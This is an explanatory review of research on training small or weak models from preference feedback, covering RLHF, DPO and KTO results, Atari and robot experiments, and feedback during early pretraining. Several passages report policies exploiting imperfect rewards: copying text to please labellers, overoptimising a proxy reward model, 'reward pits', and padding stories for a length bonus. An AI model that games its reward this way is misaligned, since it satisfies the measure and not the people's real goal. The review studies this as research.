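Labellers preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's for 96% of Reddit posts and 91% of news articles. But the trained model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the text, which it did 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Copying made the summaries more truthful. In a check of 30 summaries per dataset, 26 of the trained model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries made only claims that the text supported, compared with 6 of the original model's summaries on each dataset.

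The original model sometimes copied its source text even before training. Its news summaries began with the article's first three words 10% of the time, and training raised that to 78%. For summaries of Reddit posts, the rate rose from 1.3% to 28%. The researchers say training reinforced the copying because the original model's copied sentences were accurate and labellers had been told to penalise inaccuracy but not copying.

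The researchers also suspected that labellers were checking for copying because it was a quick way to confirm accuracy. Labellers preferred the copying model's output to the human-written summary for 96% of Reddit posts, which the researchers took as a warning sign. A simple rule that returned the first three sentences of the text beat the trained model on 55% of Reddit posts and 60% of news articles.

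When the researchers gave the model demonstrations before applying the same kind of preference training, it copied whole sentences much less often, 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news. It paraphrased instead, often badly, and only 11 of 30 Reddit summaries were accurate. The starting model strongly affected what the comparisons reinforced.

Summarisation results also depended on collecting new labels as the model changed. Labellers preferred the model trained on fresh samples to the one trained only on the original model's samples about two-thirds of the time, with 60,000 labels used for each. For the style tasks, the two methods gave similar results. The researchers caution that results varied a lot between training runs and that they could not afford to repeat the runs with human labels.

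### Better summaries from a supervised start

OpenAI returned to Reddit summaries with larger models and closer supervision of the labellers. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected about 65,000 human comparisons between pairs of summaries. They gave labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and the labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other.

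The policies had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Each went through SFT on summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts, then through PPO against a reward model trained on the comparisons. Labellers preferred the 1.3B model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. A supervised model ten times as large, without preference training, reached 43%.

A model that imitated the Reddit users perfectly would score 50% on this test, because its summaries would be indistinguishable from theirs. A model trained by imitation can score higher only by leaving out their mistakes. Training on comparisons can raise the score further, because it rewards the model's better summaries and can make them its normal output.

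The feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries, which explains about a third of the gap between feedback and supervised training at 6.7B. After an adjustment for length, labellers still preferred the feedback-trained 6.7B model's summaries to the Reddit users' about 65% of the time.

Both the 1.3B model and the larger model it was compared with had gone through SFT, so this experiment is better evidence for the value of comparisons than one that starts from an untuned model. But it doesn't show that comparisons were the best use of the labellers' time. The comparisons took thousands of hours, and Stiennon and colleagues could not also collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations, so the supervised models had to learn from what Reddit users had written.

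### How much of InstructGPT's gain came from comparisons

InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to instructions of all kinds. Its best-known result is that labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3B InstructGPT model to those of the 175B GPT-3. The small model had been trained on both demonstrations and comparisons, and GPT-3 on neither, so the result measures the effect of the whole training pipeline. It doesn't show that human preferences alone can make up for a hundredfold difference in size, though people often cite it as proof of that.

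Ouyang and colleagues report that labellers preferred the 175B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. If these judgements fit the Bradley-Terry model, the gap in scores fell from 1.73 to 0.90, so the examples closed nearly half of it without any training. SFT and preference training together account for the rest.

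These percentages don't separate the effects of the training stages, and they come from the largest model, so they can't show how much each stage improved the 1.3B model. For a small model, the Reddit experiment isolates the effect of training on comparisons much better, although summarising is a narrower task than following instructions.

### Small models can please people while losing accuracy

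Anthropic researchers trained the widest range of model sizes in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Their seven models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times as large as the one before. Crowdworkers talked with AI models and chose between two replies at each turn. They chose the more helpful reply in some conversations, while in others they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one, which the researchers treated as the worse of the two.

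The policies started from context-distilled models, which had learned to respond as if a standard prompt came before every conversation. The researchers describe this step as similar to simple prompting. Because the policies also had no SFT on demonstrations of good answers, the experiment is one of the closer tests of what comparisons can do for a base model.

One study measured accuracy on seven benchmarks, including tests of school science, general knowledge and reading. Without worked examples in the prompt, preference training lowered the small models' average accuracy but raised that of the two largest models, 13B and 52B. With worked examples, the two largest models scored about the same before and after training. The examples probably already showed them what kind of answer to give, so training helped less.

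Even so, Bai and colleagues note that models less than a fiftieth the size of the largest learned and improved, judging by crowdworkers' preferences. So preference training can make a small model win more comparisons while answering fewer test questions correctly. The researchers warn that studying only small models could lead to the wrong conclusion about large ones.

Anthropic's researchers suggest that larger models lose less accuracy because they fine-tune more effectively and are less prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases earlier learning. The setup also put small models at a disadvantage, because almost all the human comparisons were between replies from 52B models. The preference model (Anthropic's name for a reward model) therefore had to score small-model text unlike its training data. The researchers think this probably explains why small models were harder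 to train stably, and they had to cut some runs short. The mismatch may also have caused some of the lost accuracy, in which case training on comparisons between the small models' own replies might have done less damage.

The experiments also showed how reward rises as a policy moves away from its starting point. For much of training, the increase in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the gain took about four times the divergence. The researchers explain this with a small-change argument:

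1. Nobody has optimised the starting policy for this reward, so a small change in the policy can change the reward in proportion to its size.
2. KL divergence is at its minimum of zero at the starting policy, so for small changes it grows with the square of the change.
3. Reward therefore grows with the square root of KL.

When the researchers trained and scored all the policies with the same preference models, the curves of reward against divergence were roughly parallel across sizes, so at a given divergence small policies had gained about as much reward as large ones. The researchers also observe that training may have much the same effect as sampling many replies from the starting model and keeping the best. If so, a small policy can learn to produce its best replies more reliably, but it will have trouble producing much better ones.

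The size of the preference model mattered too. In one set of runs, each policy trained against a preference model of its own size. The policies trained against smaller preference models eventually scored poorly when rated with the 52B preference model. A developer with a small model therefore has good reason to use a larger preference model, provided it was trained on text like the small model's.

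### Virtually no gain up to 7B

*KTO* reports the least encouraging result for small models. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B parameters and original Llama models with 7B, 13B and 30B. They combined three human preference datasets, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, OpenAssistant and SHP. They used a subset of the preferred responses for SFT, then applied several preference-training methods, including DPO. GPT-4 judged whether each model's answer was better than the preferred response in the dataset.

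In models up to 7B parameters, preference training gave virtually no gain over SFT alone. Only the Llama 13B and 30B models matched or beat the dataset's preferred responses at least half the time, and only with some methods, including DPO. The differences between methods became statistically significant only at 13B and above.

The researchers expect that the gains would have been larger with better base models, or with SFT data that was less similar to the preference data. SFT had already taught the models to imitate preferred responses from the same collection, so the preference stage mainly added information about which responses people had rejected.

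The setup may also have held the small models back. The pairs were fixed and came from other sources, so the judgements were not about the trained model's own mistakes. All sizes also used the same general training settings, although the researchers say that the learning rate affects results more than any other setting and that smaller models may benefit from a lower one. With better tuning, some of the small models might have improved.

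Their experiments with Mistral, a newer and stronger 7B model, support the caveat about base models. They took a version of Mistral that had already gone through SFT and trained it on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI judgements. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 39.0% after SFT alone, 40.0% after DPO and 53.5% after KTO. A 7B model can therefore gain a lot from feedback, but here the gain depended heavily on the training method. This test also differed from the earlier ones in measuring accuracy rather than GPT-4's approval.

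KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) doesn't need pairs. Each response in the training data has a label, desirable or undesirable, and the researchers split ordinary pairs by labelling the winner desirable and the loser undesirable. The method gives a desirable response the value

λ · σ( β · ( log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] − z₀ ) )

and reverses the sign inside σ for an undesirable one. The weight λ sets how much each kind of response counts, and z₀ is an estimate of how far the policy as a whole has moved from the reference model, measured by KL. Training tries to raise these values. If the policy makes a good response more likely through a crude change that also shifts everything else, z₀ rises as well and cancels the benefit. To make progress, the policy has to change in a way that is more specific to good responses.

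The paper's claim that a good enough base model can skip SFT is based on the Llama 13B and 30B models, which did about as well with KTO alone as with SFT followed by KTO. DPO worked less well without SFT because the models gave much longer answers and tended to ramble and invent entire conversations. With KTO alone, the average answer length stayed about the same, which the researchers think may explain the difference.

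This finding doesn't carry over to weak models in general, because only the larger models in the experiment could do without demonstrations. For the Llama models, KTO alone beat DPO alone at all three sizes, and the difference was significant at 7B and 30B. The Pythia models showed no significant difference between the two methods, and the researchers suggest that a model needs some minimum capacity before a difference appears.

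The paper also contains a proof that, when judges disagree, DPO can produce a policy that favours the response fewer of them prefer. Suppose 60% of judges prefer response A and 40% prefer response B. With β = 0.1, the best policy under DPO multiplies the reference model's odds of A against B by (0.6/0.4)^10, or about 58. If the reference model made B more than 58 times as likely as A, the trained policy will still write B more often. A good reference model rarely starts with such a strong bias towards the worse response, but a weak one may. KTO's update favours A in this situation under the paper's default weighting, which is a reason to consider KTO when judges disagree and the starting model is weak.

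### Larger policies can gain less from the same judge

Two other studies found that larger policies gained less. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when a policy is optimised too hard against an imperfect reward model. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used the 6B reward model from InstructGPT as the true standard. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models on the pairs and then optimised policies against those models.

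Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the approximate formula

gold score = d · ( a − b · log d )

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the starting score is zero, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. The score rises at first, but the term with b eventually outweighs the gain, and further training makes the policy worse. The peak comes at d = e^(a/b − 1).

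Gao and colleagues compared 1.2B and 6B policies, both of which had gone through SFT on human demonstrations. The 6B policy started with a higher score from the gold reward model and improved less before reaching its peak. The two policies peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the small reward model overestimated their quality by almost the same amount. The smaller policy therefore had more room to improve by the gold model's standard and was no more prone to exploiting the small reward model's errors. Gao and colleagues note that they might have missed a trend because they tried only two policy sizes.

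*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) tested much larger models, from 9B to 200B, all after SFT. Its reward models learned from preference pairs for general conversation and right-or-wrong labels for tasks such as mathematics and programming. With a 32B reward model, the average gain on three reasoning benchmarks (competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science) fell from 4.4% for the 9B policy to 1.9% for the 200B policy.

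These figures are percentage points, as the 9B model's scores show. With four sampled responses per prompt, its average on the three benchmarks rose from 32.3% to 36.8%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 71.4% to 70.4%. The training made the model better at solving problems, but there is no sign that it filled gaps in the model's knowledge.

The reward model learned to score mathematics and code from right-or-wrong labels, so the gains on these benchmarks provide little evidence about the effect of human preferences alone. Hou and colleagues suspect that errors in the reward model limited how much the policies could improve, and they consider the smaller gains for larger policies a problem for RLHF. The same pattern is encouraging for someone with a smaller model, but a 9B model that already solves 48% of competition mathematics problems is not weak at the task.

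### Do the results conflict?

The studies differ in their starting models, their feedback and the results they measured.

| Study | Policy sizes | Starting point | Source of feedback | Result as policies got larger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 1.3B and 6.7B | SFT | Human comparisons, with a reward model as large as the policy | Better final summaries |
| Bai and colleagues | 13M to 52B | Context distillation, no SFT on demonstrations | Human comparisons, mostly of 52B models' replies | Accuracy losses gave way to gains without worked examples |
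| Ethayarajh and colleagues | 1.4B to 30B | SFT on preferred responses | Fixed datasets of human preferences | Virtually no gain up to 7B, better results at 13B and 30B |
| Gao and colleagues | 1.2B and 6B | SFT | A 6B reward model in place of people | Smaller gain |
| Hou and colleagues | 9B to 200B | SFT | Preference pairs and correctness labels | Smaller gain |

Some of the disagreement comes from confusing a model's final quality with its improvement. In the Reddit experiment, the 6.7B model wrote better summaries than the 1.3B model, and the researchers concluded that training on human feedback benefits from scale. In the experiment with the gold reward model, the larger policy improved less from its starting point. These results are compatible because a larger model can be better before training and remain better afterward, even if it improves less.

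The reward model also grew with the policy in the Reddit experiment, but Gao's and Hou's teams held it fixed when they compared policies. A fixed reward model may become less useful as policies improve, because they make fewer mistakes that it can detect. With four samples per prompt, Hou's 9B policy gained 2.8 points on the three reasoning benchmarks from a 9B reward model and 4.5 points from a 32B one. The 32B reward model was more than three times the size of the 9B policy but less than a sixth the size of the 200B policy, which might have gained more from a reward model larger than itself. However, Hou's team also tried a 200B reward model and still saw gains shrink with policy size, so the reward model is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

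Accuracy gains measured in points are hard to compare between models that start at different levels. For a small model that starts at 32%, a gain of 4.4 points removes 6.5% of the errors. If a larger model started at 60%, a gain of 1.9 points would remove about 4.8% of its errors. By that measure the two gains would be much closer, though the smaller model's would still be larger.

The conflicting results between 1B and 7B are harder to explain. Ethayarajh and colleagues found virtually no gain in that range, while the 1.2B policy in Gao and colleagues' experiment improved more than the 6B one, and the 1.3B Reddit model easily beat a much larger supervised model. I think much of the conflict comes from the source of the training responses. PPO trains the small model on its own responses, whereas most of the information in fixed pairs from other sources may concern distinctions that the model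 can't yet use. The Reddit task was also much narrower than open conversation, and it is easier for a small model to become good at one thing. None of these experiments changed only the source of the responses or only the breadth of the task, so we don't know how much each contributed.

In the Anthropic experiments, which used one method across nearly the whole range of model sizes, the reward gained at a given KL divergence was similar across sizes. This is evidence against a single curve in which gains are small for tiny models, largest for medium-sized ones and small again for very large ones, though one could be fitted to the results above. Accuracy on other tasks changed more clearly with size. Size may therefore affect the side effects of preference training more consistently than it affects the gain in preference itself.

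These comparisons also don't show what happens as a policy's successes at the task become rare. Except in the Anthropic experiments, the smaller policies had gone through SFT before the comparison, so they could already attempt the task.

### Newer models of 3B

Ethayarajh and colleagues also list results for Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, a newer small model that its developers had already trained to follow instructions. After KTO on UltraFeedback's AI judgements, it solved 60.4% of the GSM8K problems and scored 16.6 on AlpacaEval, an automated comparison of answers to instructions that corrects for their length. The base version of Llama 3 8B, trained with KTO on the same dataset, scored 57.9% and 11.3. Llama did much better on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, scoring 65.3% to Qwen's 20.4%.

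The list gives no scores for Qwen before KTO, so these results can't show how much the feedback helped. They show that parameter count has become a poor guide to which model is weak, since the 3B model was ahead on two tests and far behind on the third. Another round of SFT before KTO raised Qwen's BIG-Bench Hard score to 32.4% but lowered its AlpacaEval score to 13.0, so the best training sequence for this small model depended on the task. Other researchers have compared SFT and DPO at 1B, 3B and 8B, and some have given feedback to models pretrained on about as much text as a child encounters, which separates the effect of having little data from the effect of having few parameters.

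## Learning from comparisons with no competent starting policy in games and simulated robots

Every language model described so far could write some English before anyone compared its outputs. Researchers in games and simulated robotics have tried the harder case of starting from a neural network with random parameters, whose first movements are little more than twitching. In several of these tasks, training on comparisons alone produced competent behaviour that a random policy would practically never show.

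### From twitching to a backflip

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players that never saw the task's own reward or score. Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the simulator, and a policy gradient method adjusts it to earn more reward from the current reward model.
2. The system cuts clips of one to two seconds from this behaviour and shows a person two of them. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie, or says that the two can't be compared, in which case the system drops the pair.
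3. The reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far, and its updated scores go back to the first process.

The reward model scores each time step, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses the difference between two clips' total scores to predict how often people will prefer one to the other. If one 25-step clip scores 0.04 higher than the other at every step, its total is 1 point higher, and the formula predicts that people will prefer it 73% of the time. The researchers assumed that one answer in ten was random, which lowers this to 71%. A single judgement about a whole clip therefore helps set the rewards for individual steps, so the policy gets feedback during an episode and not just at the end.

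To choose pairs, the researchers trained three reward models on different random samples of the comparisons. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, had each model predict the winners, and showed people the pairs on which the predictions varied most. They expected people's answers to be most useful where the models disagreed. Disagreement was only a rough guide, and in some tasks choosing pairs at random worked better.

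A quarter of the comparisons for the robots, and 500 of the 5,500 for each Atari game, came from a randomly initialised policy. The rest came from the policy as it improved, and these were essential. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model learned only part of the task. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't score, so the same rally repeated indefinitely.

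To train a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper to do a backflip, the researchers themselves compared 900 pairs of clips of the robot. This took less than an hour, while the policy gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The robot learned to flip, land upright and flip again. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, but it produced a less elegant flip.

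Christiano and colleagues also tested eight standard robot tasks, such as running and balancing a pole. With 700 human comparisons per task, the policies nearly matched ones trained on the true reward. Contractors gave the feedback for six of the tasks and an author gave it for the other two. There was only one training run per task.

### Mixed results in Atari

Learning from comparisons was harder in Atari games. The researchers compared human labels with synthetic ones, which a program generated by choosing the clip that earned more reward in the game. In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic comparisons gave results close to or as good as training on the game's reward. In Breakout and Space Invaders, the agents improved a lot but never matched the results of training on that reward. Human labels usually worked about as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse, but in Q*bert the agent trained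 on human labels never got past the first level. The researchers suspect that short clips of Q*bert are confusing to judge.

In the racing game Enduro, the player scores by overtaking cars, and an agent that drives at random rarely overtakes any. The agent therefore learned little from the game's reward or from synthetic labels, which were based only on the score. It learned more from human labels because the labellers tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, even while the agent still rarely passed one.

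### Games that needed demonstrations

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) studied what happens when early play gives judges too little to compare in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They chose nine games, including three known to be hard to explore (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye). An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each. The agent first learned to imitate these recordings, then trained on comparisons of its own play, keeping the recordings in its training data throughout. Most experiments used synthetic labels based on the game's reward.

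The table gives approximate scores after training with 6,800 synthetic comparisons. The runs with demonstrations also used about 1,000 automatic labels, each ranking a clip from a demonstration above a clip of the agent's early play.

| Game | Comparisons only | With demonstrations and automatic labels | Expert's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Montezuma's Revenge | No progress | 3,000 | 33,220 |
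| Private Eye | No progress | 52,000 | 72,415 |
| Q*bert | 5,800 | 14,000 | 89,210 |
| BeamRider | 3,000 | 4,100 | 16,204 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 | −8 |
| Breakout | 100 | 85 | 38 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 1,200 | 641 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 500 | 74,374 |

Demonstrations also helped greatly in Hero, where the agent reached a score of 35,000 with them, while extra comparisons without demonstrations didn't help. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, significantly improved performance. In Enduro, demonstrations hurt performance because the expert played worse than the agent could learn to play by itself.

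In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, points are so rare that both clips in a pair often earn none. A synthetic judge labels such pairs as ties, so the reward model learns little about which behavior is better. Demonstrations take the agent to parts of the game where clips differ in score.

Human judges did worse than the synthetic judge in Montezuma's Revenge, although in Enduro they had helped by favouring promising exploration. They penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. The researchers also found that preferring clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring could create "reward pits", where the agent repeats a fruitless behaviour because the reward model scores it well. Labelling errors, at a rate of 5 to 10%, did more damage in Montezuma's Revenge than in most games.

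Whether a game needs demonstrations also depends on the learning algorithm. In Q*bert, Christiano and colleagues' earlier method scored 13,000 with 5,500 synthetic comparisons and no demonstrations, nearly as much as Ibarz and colleagues' agent scored with demonstrations. In Enduro, the earlier method scored 0 with synthetic labels, while Ibarz and colleagues' agent scored 1,600 without demonstrations. The evidence that comparisons alone are not enough is therefore strongest for Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, although Christiano and colleagues didn't try either game.

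### Seeking variety before asking anyone

Demonstrations require someone who can do the task. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, instead had the agent explore by itself before anyone judged it. They point out that a random policy visits few states and moves incoherently, so people find its clips difficult to compare. For the first 10,000 time steps, their agent therefore received a reward for novelty:

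r = log ‖ s − s_k ‖

Here s is the current state, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints, and s_k is its k-th nearest neighbour among the states visited so far. A robot that repeats the same twitch stays close to earlier states and receives little reward, while one that rolls over or kicks receives more. Once the comparisons began, the method also reused old experience, recalculating the reward of every stored step whenever the reward model changed.

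With 1,400 comparisons from a program that knew the true reward, the method matched an agent trained directly on that reward in three walking and running tasks. The researchers' reimplementation of the earlier method, even with up to 2,100 comparisons, did not match an agent trained directly on the true reward with the same underlying algorithm. Adding the exploration phase to the earlier method improved it on two of the three robots, so the benefit didn't depend on the rest of the new algorithm.

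Lee and colleagues then judged clips themselves and taught Hopper to backflip with 50 comparisons, one eighteenth as many as in the earlier experiment. However, the two experiments used different learning algorithms and had no common measure of how good the flips were. Fifty is also unusually few; the researchers allowed 25,000 or 50,000 scripted comparisons for the robot-arm tasks of opening a drawer and sweeping an object into a hole.

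Later methods tie exploration more closely to the feedback. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds a bonus for behaviour that several reward models score differently, and researchers have since applied this idea to language models. *SENIOR* (2025) selects pairs of clips with clearly different motions because these are easier to judge. Random exploration can also damage a real robot arm, so *OHP-RL* (2026) lets a person intervene during training and treats each intervention as a sign of what the person prefers.

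### Why random behaviour was enough in some tasks

Christiano and colleagues told contractors to prefer the clip in which Hopper's centre moved further to the right, and to break near-ties by its height. Two randomly moving robots will usually differ in distance or height, so even the first pairs contain information about how to move, even if no clip shows a successful hop. The same is probably true of the backflip, since a judge can favour a robot that tips backwards or leaves the ground long before any robot completes a flip.

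The policy also has to be able to act on that information. In a physics simulator, a slightly stronger push usually produces a slightly different movement, so some random variations on the current behaviour are small improvements. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) randomly varied the parameters of simple linear controllers and used the resulting rewards to update them. On standard simulated walking tasks, this method learned from as little experience as the best alternatives of the time. It used the simulator's reward, not comparisons, but it could hardly have worked unless small changes gave measurable gains. These tasks may be unusually easy to learn this way, however. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) suggests that policies succeed on them more by exploiting the simulator's approximations than by learning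 to walk sensibly.

In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) tested whether random play reveals the best actions in 155 game levels and small grid worlds where the same actions always have the same results. For every state, they calculated the average total reward from taking each action once and then playing at random until the end. In 104 of the 155 environments, always choosing the action with the highest average was optimal. PPO, the algorithm used for InstructGPT, solved 80 of these 104 (77%) within 5 million steps, but only 15 of the other 51 (29%).

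In many games, a good first move improves the outcome even if every later move is random. In the worst case, only one sequence of actions earns any reward, and with A possible actions at each of T steps, an algorithm may have to try nearly all A^T sequences to find it. Laidlaw and colleagues used the games' own rewards, so human feedback could make some of the hard cases easier by rewarding partial progress, as it did in Enduro.

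### Random text gives judges almost nothing to compare

The equivalent of a randomly initialised robot policy is a language model that picks every token at random. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, the number of possible 20-token strings is

30,000^20 = 3^20 × 10^80 ≈ 3.5 × 10^89

This number doesn't by itself explain why text is harder. An Atari agent with 18 possible actions has more possible action sequences than that after 72 steps, about five seconds of play, but many of them have nearly the same effect. In Pong, all that matters is where the paddle ends up, and a paddle that just misses the ball is visibly closer to success than one at the wrong end of the screen.

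Random choices are much less likely to produce sensible text than useful behavior in a game or simulated robot. Suppose, as a rough guess, that about 30 of 30,000 tokens would sensibly continue a note at each position. A random 20-token string would then be sensible with probability (1/1,000)^20, or 10^−60. Two random strings would both look like gibberish, so a judge would have little reason to prefer either.

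A judge could still reward relevant words. If 300 tokens relate to thanking a neighbour for feeding a cat, about 18% of random 20-token strings contain at least one of them, so comparisons could make those words more common. For the model to produce sentences, the judge would next have to reward word order, one construction at a time. A model learns the same regularities much faster through pretraining because ordinary text supplies a correct next token at every position.

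Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) faced this problem in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, when they applied reinforcement learning to translation, summarisation and image captioning, using automatic scores as rewards. They considered it extremely difficult to start from a random model because there are so many possible sentences, so they began with a model trained to predict the next word and only gradually let it learn from its own outputs.

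Text adventure games fall between Atari and free text in the number of possible actions. In Zork, an agent types commands of up to five words from a 697-word vocabulary, which allows about 1.64 × 10^14 commands at each step, according to *Situated Language Learning via Interactive Narratives* (2021). *Interactive Fiction Games* (2019) reduces the problem by giving the agent sentence patterns with up to two blanks, which supply some of the grammar it would otherwise have to discover. For a typical game with a 700-word vocabulary, this leaves about 98 million commands, compared with 240 billion four-word strings.

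### How far the comparison with language models goes

A weak base model is a much better starting point than a random text generator, because pretraining has already made most of its output recognisable as language. Its samples may differ in tone, relevance or number of mistakes, much as two clips of Hopper differ in distance travelled. The robot experiments support the idea that comparisons can then teach the model a behaviour it doesn't yet show, provided it can get there through intermediate stages that judges can recognise.

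The game and robot results don't show how many language tasks have such stages. For the worksheet-writing model, learning to write a thank-you note may be more like early play in Montezuma's Revenge, where many pairs were ties. Demonstrations got the Atari agents past that point, and supervised fine-tuning often does the same for language models, although researchers disagree about whether it has to come first.

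The training objectives also differ. Christiano and colleagues gave their policies a small bonus for entropy, which measures how unpredictable a policy's choices are. For a single choice among N actions, the KL divergence from a uniformly random policy is log N minus the entropy, so the bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with that random policy as the reference. It encourages the agent to keep trying different actions. In RLHF for language models, the reference is normally the starting model, so the penalty discourages a model that starts out writing worksheets from trying anything else.

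## Giving feedback to language models early in their training

Feedback can start at any point in pretraining, as a network goes from producing random tokens to producing readable text. Some researchers have added feedback to small models trained on about as much text as a child hears. Others have saved copies of a larger model during pretraining, called checkpoints, and given each copy the same feedback training. Almost all of this feedback came from larger language models or automatic checks, because it would be impractical for people to judge a half-trained model's output hundreds of thousands of times.

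### From the first training steps

Ma, Wang and Chai (2024), in *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch*, gave feedback to a randomly initialised language model, the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The training repeated a cycle of three ordinary next-token steps and one PPO step. In the PPO step, the student model completed a sentence from its first five tokens, and a teacher model completed the same sentence. The teacher had the same architecture but had already trained for 100,000 steps. Both completions entered the update with a reward of

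r = log( n̂ / n )

Here n is the student's current training step, and n̂ is an estimate of the step at which a model normally starts to write text like the completion. The estimate came from a 7B model that the researchers fine-tuned on over 2.5 million samples from the teacher's checkpoints. Text typical of step 5,000 gets a reward of log 10 if the student writes it at step 500, and −log 10 if the student still writes it at step 50,000. The researchers removed the KL penalty so the student could move freely away from its starting point.

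They measured how soon the student learned words. A word counted as learned when its surprisal (the negative log of the probability that the model gives the word where it actually occurs) had fallen halfway from its highest to its lowest value. These are the approximate results for common words, with a training corpus of under 100 million words:

| Training | Step at which words were learned |
| --- | --- |
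| Next-token prediction only | 870 |
| With the student's own attempts | 790 |
| With the teacher's completions | 400 |
| With both | 130 |

The student's own attempts made little difference without the teacher, and on a second corpus, of books, they slightly delayed learning. This is to be expected when nearly all of a model's early samples are gibberish. The student's attempts helped a lot once it had learned from the teacher's completions what better text looked like.

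The advantage had disappeared by the end of the 10,000-step runs. The student's vocabulary was then no larger than that of a model trained only on next-token prediction, and the two did about equally well on tests of language understanding. The student learned faster partly because the teacher had already done far more ordinary pretraining. When the researchers kept 40 words out of the teacher's completions, the student learned those words more slowly.

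### The BabyLM interaction track

BabyLM is a yearly competition to train language models on a human-sized amount of text, at most 100 million words. A child hears roughly 100 million to 1 billion words by the age of 13. The official corpus includes speech to children, film subtitles, children's stories and Simple English Wikipedia. *BabyLM Turns 3* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) announced a track for 2025 in which a larger "teacher" model could teach the competing "student" model. The student could receive the teacher's text but not its internal probabilities, and that text counted towards the 100 million words. The student could generate at most 100 million words of its own.

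The organisers designed two example baselines. The first used PPO with a reward model trained on recorded conversations between children and their caregivers. The reward model predicted whether a caregiver would follow an utterance with a "communicative response". An utterance received a reward of 0 if it was likely to draw such a response and 1 otherwise, presumably because caregivers often respond in this way when something is unclear. Utterances that were too short, or that didn't end within 20 tokens, received −1. This feedback is the closest to human judgement in these experiments, but the caregivers were responding to children's sentences, not the model's.

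The second baseline used SimPO, a method related to DPO that needs no reference model. The student used the small GPT-2 architecture, with about 100 million parameters, and the teacher was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In each of 20 rounds, the student completed passages from the corpus and the teacher revised the completions to make them more grammatical, coherent and relevant. The student first trained to imitate the revised text, then trained on pairs in which the teacher's version was preferred to its own.

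In *Once Upon a Time*, Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025) compared this SimPO model with a model of the same architecture trained for ten ordinary passes through the corpus. They tested both on BLiMP, which measures how often a model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability when two sentences differ in one point of grammar. Guessing scores 50%. The SimPO model scored 72.2% and the ordinary model 74.9%. On a test of entity tracking, which asks where things end up after a series of described changes, the SimPO model scored 28.1% and the ordinary model 31.5%. The SimPO model had only seven ordinary passes and two mixed ones, so some of the gap may come from having less pretraining.

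### Better stories, unchanged grammar

Mayer Martins and colleagues also ran their own experiment, which gives the clearest evidence of a minimum amount of pretraining. They trained the same small architecture on 90 million words, going through them ten times, and saved checkpoints along the way. From six of these, after 20 million to 900 million words of reading, they started PPO. The model continued one fixed opening about a faraway land, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored the story from 0 to 3 on each of readability, coherence and creativity. There were no pairwise comparisons. Apart from a KL penalty, the reward was

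R = ( (s₁ + s₂ + s₃) / 9 + 0.4 · L / 100 ) / 1.4

where the s terms are the three scores and L is the length of the story in tokens, up to 90. A 25-token story that scores zero on everything earns 0.07, and a 90-token one earns 0.26. A model too weak to earn any points from the teacher can therefore still increase its reward by writing longer nonsense.

With feedback, the checkpoint pretrained on 20 million words wrote longer stories, but the teacher still scored them at almost zero. The researchers estimate that a model needs between 20 million and 50 million words of pretraining before feedback is useful. The checkpoints at 90 million and 200 million words improved the most, while the one at 900 million improved less but reached the highest scores.

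Each run used 331,200 stories. After feedback, the 90-million-word model averaged 2.3 points out of 9, more than the 500-million-word model had scored before feedback. The researchers therefore say the feedback, which used 1 million words of input, was worth 410 million words of pretraining. That comparison leaves out the 20 million words that the model wrote during training. The feedback also took 20 GPU hours, while pretraining on all 900 million words took less than 10.

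The 900-million-word model's benchmark scores hardly changed:

| Test | Before feedback | After feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLiMP (grammar) | 77.52% | 77.53% |
| BLiMP supplement (dialogue and questions) | 56.62% | 56.72% |
| EWoK (basic world knowledge) | 51.36% | 51.41% |
| COMPS (properties of things) | 55.20% | 55.18% |
| Entity tracking | 30.34% | 33.11% |
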